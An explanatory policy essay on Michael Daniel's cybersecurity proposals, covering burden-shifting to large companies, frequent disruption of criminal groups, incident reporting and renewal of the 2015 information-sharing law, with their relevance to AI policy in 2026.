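Daniel wants large technology companies to take over security work that now falls on ordinary users, usually with something in return. He wants governments and companies to disrupt criminal groups far more often, and he wants victims to report serious incidents. In 2025 he also pressed Congress to renew the law that protects companies when they share threat data. He did not apply these proposals to AI. They are still relevant to the AI policies of 2026, but most would take years, and some of the people warning about AI think defenders have much less time.

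Daniel's proposals rest on his view that cybersecurity would stay hard even if engineers solved the technical problems. In a Harvard Business Review essay, *Why Is Cybersecurity So Hard?* (2017), he accepted that those problems are real, since nobody knows how to write software without bugs, but said cybersecurity is also hard partly because law, policy and practice in the field are not yet fully developed. On Afternoon Cyber Tea in 2023, he said that many of the internet's troublesome features are "the result of policy choices that we have made," and that people can make different ones.

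In IT Security Guru's January 2026 interview, *Why Cybersecurity Is Now a Core Business Risk*, Daniel said it was not clear whether AI would favor the intruder or the defender. He thought it "entirely possible" that AI would favor defenders and let them eliminate whole classes of vulnerabilities. That would shrink the technical part of the problem, but not the part that comes from policy choices.

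### Moving the burden off users

Daniel complained in 2023 that society makes end users responsible for every aspect of their own security. The clerk at the invented manufacturer has to spot the fake email, and the manufacturer has to find and repair its server. He would give more of this work to the organizations best able to do it, such as internet providers, cloud companies and software makers. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy had the same aim, and he praised it for containing actual ideas.

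He thinks companies that take on such duties should often get something in return. As a precedent, he cites the Cold War, when the US government compensated telecommunications companies for national security work such as giving certain calls priority. But he told the McCrary Institute in 2024 that some industries, including software and cybersecurity, had made enough money that they could perhaps take on part of the burden without help.

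His most detailed example is the denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with junk traffic until it stops working. Internet providers can recognize much of this traffic and could refuse to deliver it. Daniel wants the law to protect providers that act in good faith but accidentally block some legitimate traffic too. To see why they might want that protection, suppose a provider carries a billion legitimate connections a day and its filter wrongly blocks one in ten million. That could bring 100 complaints a day, while most of the benefit goes to websites that may not be the provider's customers. Daniel conceded that attackers would learn to disguise their junk traffic, and AI could well help them, but he expected filtering to remove a lot of it.

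Daniel would treat software somewhat like cars. Carmakers are liable for brakes that fail, but not for people who drive dangerously. Software makers have almost no liability for how their products perform. He also wants products to come with safe default settings, because many people never change them, and suggested that governments and critical infrastructure companies could refuse to buy software whose maker can't show that it designed for security from the start. When his host, Frank Cilluffo, asked whether these measures might make users careless, Daniel replied that users should keep some of the responsibility, just as drivers still have to wear seatbelts.

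Customers would probably still save money even if companies passed the cost on to them, though Daniel didn't discuss this in either interview. Suppose 10,000 customers each spend $1,000 a year working around a weakness that the software maker could remove for $2 million. If the maker passed on the full cost, each customer would pay $200 instead of $1,000. These figures are invented, and real costs are much harder to estimate. Customers wouldn't save money where the maker's fix isn't cheaper than their own workarounds.

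Concentration of power seems a more serious problem. If a few cloud and software companies handle most of the world's security, a mistake at one of them affects nearly everyone, and smaller competitors may not be able to afford the new duties. Daniel said in the same conversation that people keep discovering critical companies they had overlooked. He didn't connect this to moving the burden, although his plan would make some of those companies even more critical.

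Some of the work already falls on organizations with very little money. When investigators seize a criminal's web domain, a nonprofit called Shadowserver often holds it. In 2024, Shadowserver relied mainly on philanthropy, largely from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. Daniel would like steadier funding for such functions, from governments or from fees like those for registering a domain. He would regulate them as public utilities only if market incentives failed. He also wants dedicated funding for NIST's vulnerability database.

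### Disrupting criminals more often

Daniel wants cybercriminals arrested where possible, but he puts more weight on disabling their computer networks and cutting off their money. He jokes that this should happen so often that the media stops reporting it. "We're not going to arrest our way out of the problem," he said in 2023. Many cybercriminals live in countries that shelter them, mainly Russia, and catching one or two people every couple of years makes little difference to the cybercrime business.

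The frequency of disruption matters because criminal groups re-form. Suppose, as an invented example, that each disruption puts a ransomware group out of business for two months. If it happens every two years, the group loses about 8% of its working time, which it can tolerate. If it happens every four months, the group loses half. AI could weaken this effect by helping criminals rebuild their tools. If a group needed only two weeks to recover, disruption every four months would take away only about 12% of its working time. But AI would probably help less with restoring a group's reputation among other criminals than with replacing its software.

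Daniel accepts that others will replace whatever governments shut down. He told the McCrary Institute that going after the services criminals use to turn cryptocurrency into cash wouldn't stop new ones from appearing, but would make crime harder and less profitable. That is a fair argument for disruption if it costs criminals more than it costs the people doing it, but he didn't try to show that it does.

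He thinks governments can't do this alone, because private companies see much of the criminal activity and run many of the networks it depends on. In counterterrorism, by contrast, governments hold most of the information and capabilities. Daniel therefore wants operational collaboration, in which government and companies coordinate the timing of their actions as well as exchange information. Personal relationships already make some of this possible, but he also wants permanent institutions with rules about who can take part and when.

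Daniel would put the Justice Department in charge of campaigns against particular criminals, with support from the intelligence agencies and sometimes from the military's Cyber Command. He would accept disabling a criminal network inside Russia even if that meant losing a source of intelligence. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency already works with companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Daniel said in 2024 that the collaborative helped companies respond to incidents and prepare for expected ones, as it did before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but he had seen no evidence that it organized campaigns against particular criminals.

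Daniel doesn't want victims to break into their attackers' computers, a practice known as "hacking back," which he called "a really bad idea." He wants companies to act on their own networks and within existing law. According to Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026), the administration wants to create incentives for companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks." That could be roughly what Daniel has in mind or go well beyond it, depending on which networks it lets companies act on.

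Microsoft and its partners disrupted EvilTokens, the AI-assisted fraud service Kapko described. This looks like the kind of action Daniel wants, but one case doesn't show that disruptions are happening often enough to hurt criminals.

Daniel helped start the Cybercrime Atlas, a World Economic Forum project that compiles what companies know about the criminal economy into "maps" meant to help investigators choose targets. A map might show that many groups use the same four services to cash out, or that most of the hosting companies willing to shelter criminals are in one country, which other governments could pressure. Governments could then save their own investigators for information that only governments can get.

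The project also tries to identify people. Daniel pointed out that the colorful names security companies give attackers refer to sets of behavior, and that nobody can arrest or sanction "Sparkly Kitten." He said in July 2023 that the Atlas was finally moving forward. In that interview and the one in 2024, he explained its purpose but gave no example of a criminal group it had helped to disrupt.

### Reporting incidents

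Many governments have been moving to require reports of significant cyber incidents, particularly from organizations that run critical infrastructure. Daniel supports this if the rules are well designed. He told Afternoon Cyber Tea that good reports would supply missing data on how often incidents happen and where they are concentrated, so that defenders could use their resources better.

Voluntary reports can't easily show whether attacks are increasing. If 1,000 companies are attacked and a fifth of them report it, the government hears of 200 attacks. If 1,000 are attacked again the next year but twice as many report it, the government hears of 400, and attacks seem to have doubled when the number hasn't changed. This makes it harder to tell how much AI has increased cybercrime. Mandatory reports would give a better count of attacks, though victims often can't tell whether the attacker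 used AI. Daniel did not discuss using mandatory reports to measure AI's effect on cybercrime.

The main objection to incident reporting is that victims have to fill in forms while they are trying to recover. To address this, Daniel worked with the Institute for Security and Technology, other nonprofits and some companies on model versions of the reports. In his own experience of incidents, reliable figures took a month or two, which suggests that a first report should require very little information.

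### The 2015 information-sharing law

Suppose the manufacturer's security company wants to send competitors the address of the server that received the stolen data. Its lawyers might worry that cooperation between competitors breaks antitrust law, or that a regulator will use the information against the company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of that risk. Daniel (2025), in *The Case for Reauthorizing CISA 2015*, lists protections including an antitrust exemption, liability protection and an exemption from public-records requests. In return, companies must remove personal information. Federal agencies may use what they receive only for cybersecurity and a limited set of serious threats and crimes. The Act also requires the government to share what it knows with companies.

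Privacy groups feared that the law would increase government surveillance. Daniel replied that inspectors general had found no significant problems in their most recent report, from January 2024, and that he knew of no major ones that outside groups had publicly identified. The FBI complained that companies get the protections only if they send information to the government through the Department of Homeland Security. It wanted to receive the information directly, but Congress couldn't agree to that after Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance. Daniel thinks the FBI's worries were also overstated, noting that it issued 17 joint advisories with the cybersecurity agency in 2024, up from one in 2016.

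Daniel had argued for renewing the Act since at least February 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *CTA’s Daniel argues for reauthorizing cyber threat sharing law*). He wanted Congress to make it permanent with almost no changes except a new name, because people kept confusing the Act with the agency that has the same initials. He acknowledges that he has an interest in the outcome, since the Alliance relies on the Act's definitions and antitrust exemption.

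Congress let the law lapse on 30 September 2025 anyway. It restored the law on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*. By March the law had lapsed again and Congress had passed another short extension, according to CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). In May, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration was working on faster sharing in both directions, including through the Act. Nextgov reported that the administration would seek a long-term renewal, which Congress had not yet passed.

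Daniel had predicted that a lapse would bring back legal uncertainty and reduce sharing, and he seems to have been broadly right. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that sharing slowed after the 2025 lapse but did not collapse. A health-sector security chief saw companies become less willing to give the government important threat information, and others in industry said they were involving lawyers more.

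His essay on the law doesn't mention AI, but one of his suggestions applies well to it. He wanted Congress, after renewing the Act, to consider extending it to "indicators of behavior," descriptions of an intruder's actions that should stay useful longer than file fingerprints. The American Security Project links the Act to AI more directly, noting that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative's guide to sharing information about AI threats relied on the Act's protections.

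### AI policy in 2026

Daniel seems to have discussed AI regulation publicly only once, in a vendor's webinar. Abnormal AI's *AI, People, and Policy* (2025) quotes him as saying that most governments were still working out what they wanted to regulate. He also warned that a company selling in Germany, Israel and the United States couldn't follow three different sets of rules. He does not appear to have taken a public position on testing frontier models, restricting access to models that are good at hacking, or making AI developers liable for harm.

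Later, in June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for certain frontier models and told federal agencies to find vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, according to *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* (Tews, 2026). Coordinating repairs is fairly close to Daniel's idea of moving work away from individual users, though each company still has to install the repairs.

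In October Trump announced an AI task force headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had no visible role, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Experts cited a month later in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency.

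By Daniel's reasoning, the agency's absence would matter more for helping companies prepare for attacks and respond to them, which he credited it with doing, than for campaigns against criminals, which he never wanted it to lead. It would also matter for information sharing, because the agency's parent department is the channel through which companies can safely share information with the government. A task force led by the intelligence director could also revive the fears of surveillance that shaped the 2015 Act.

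Some of his proposals may take longer than the "limited window" that defenders have to prepare for AI attacks, according to an open letter reported by CBS News. In 2023 Daniel expected governments and companies to spend the next one to three years working out how to collaborate, and foresaw large advances over the next decade or so. Software liability and permanent institutions for disrupting criminals could easily take that long. Other proposals could move faster. Congress could renew the 2015 Act permanently in a single bill, and a software company could ship safer default settings with its next update.
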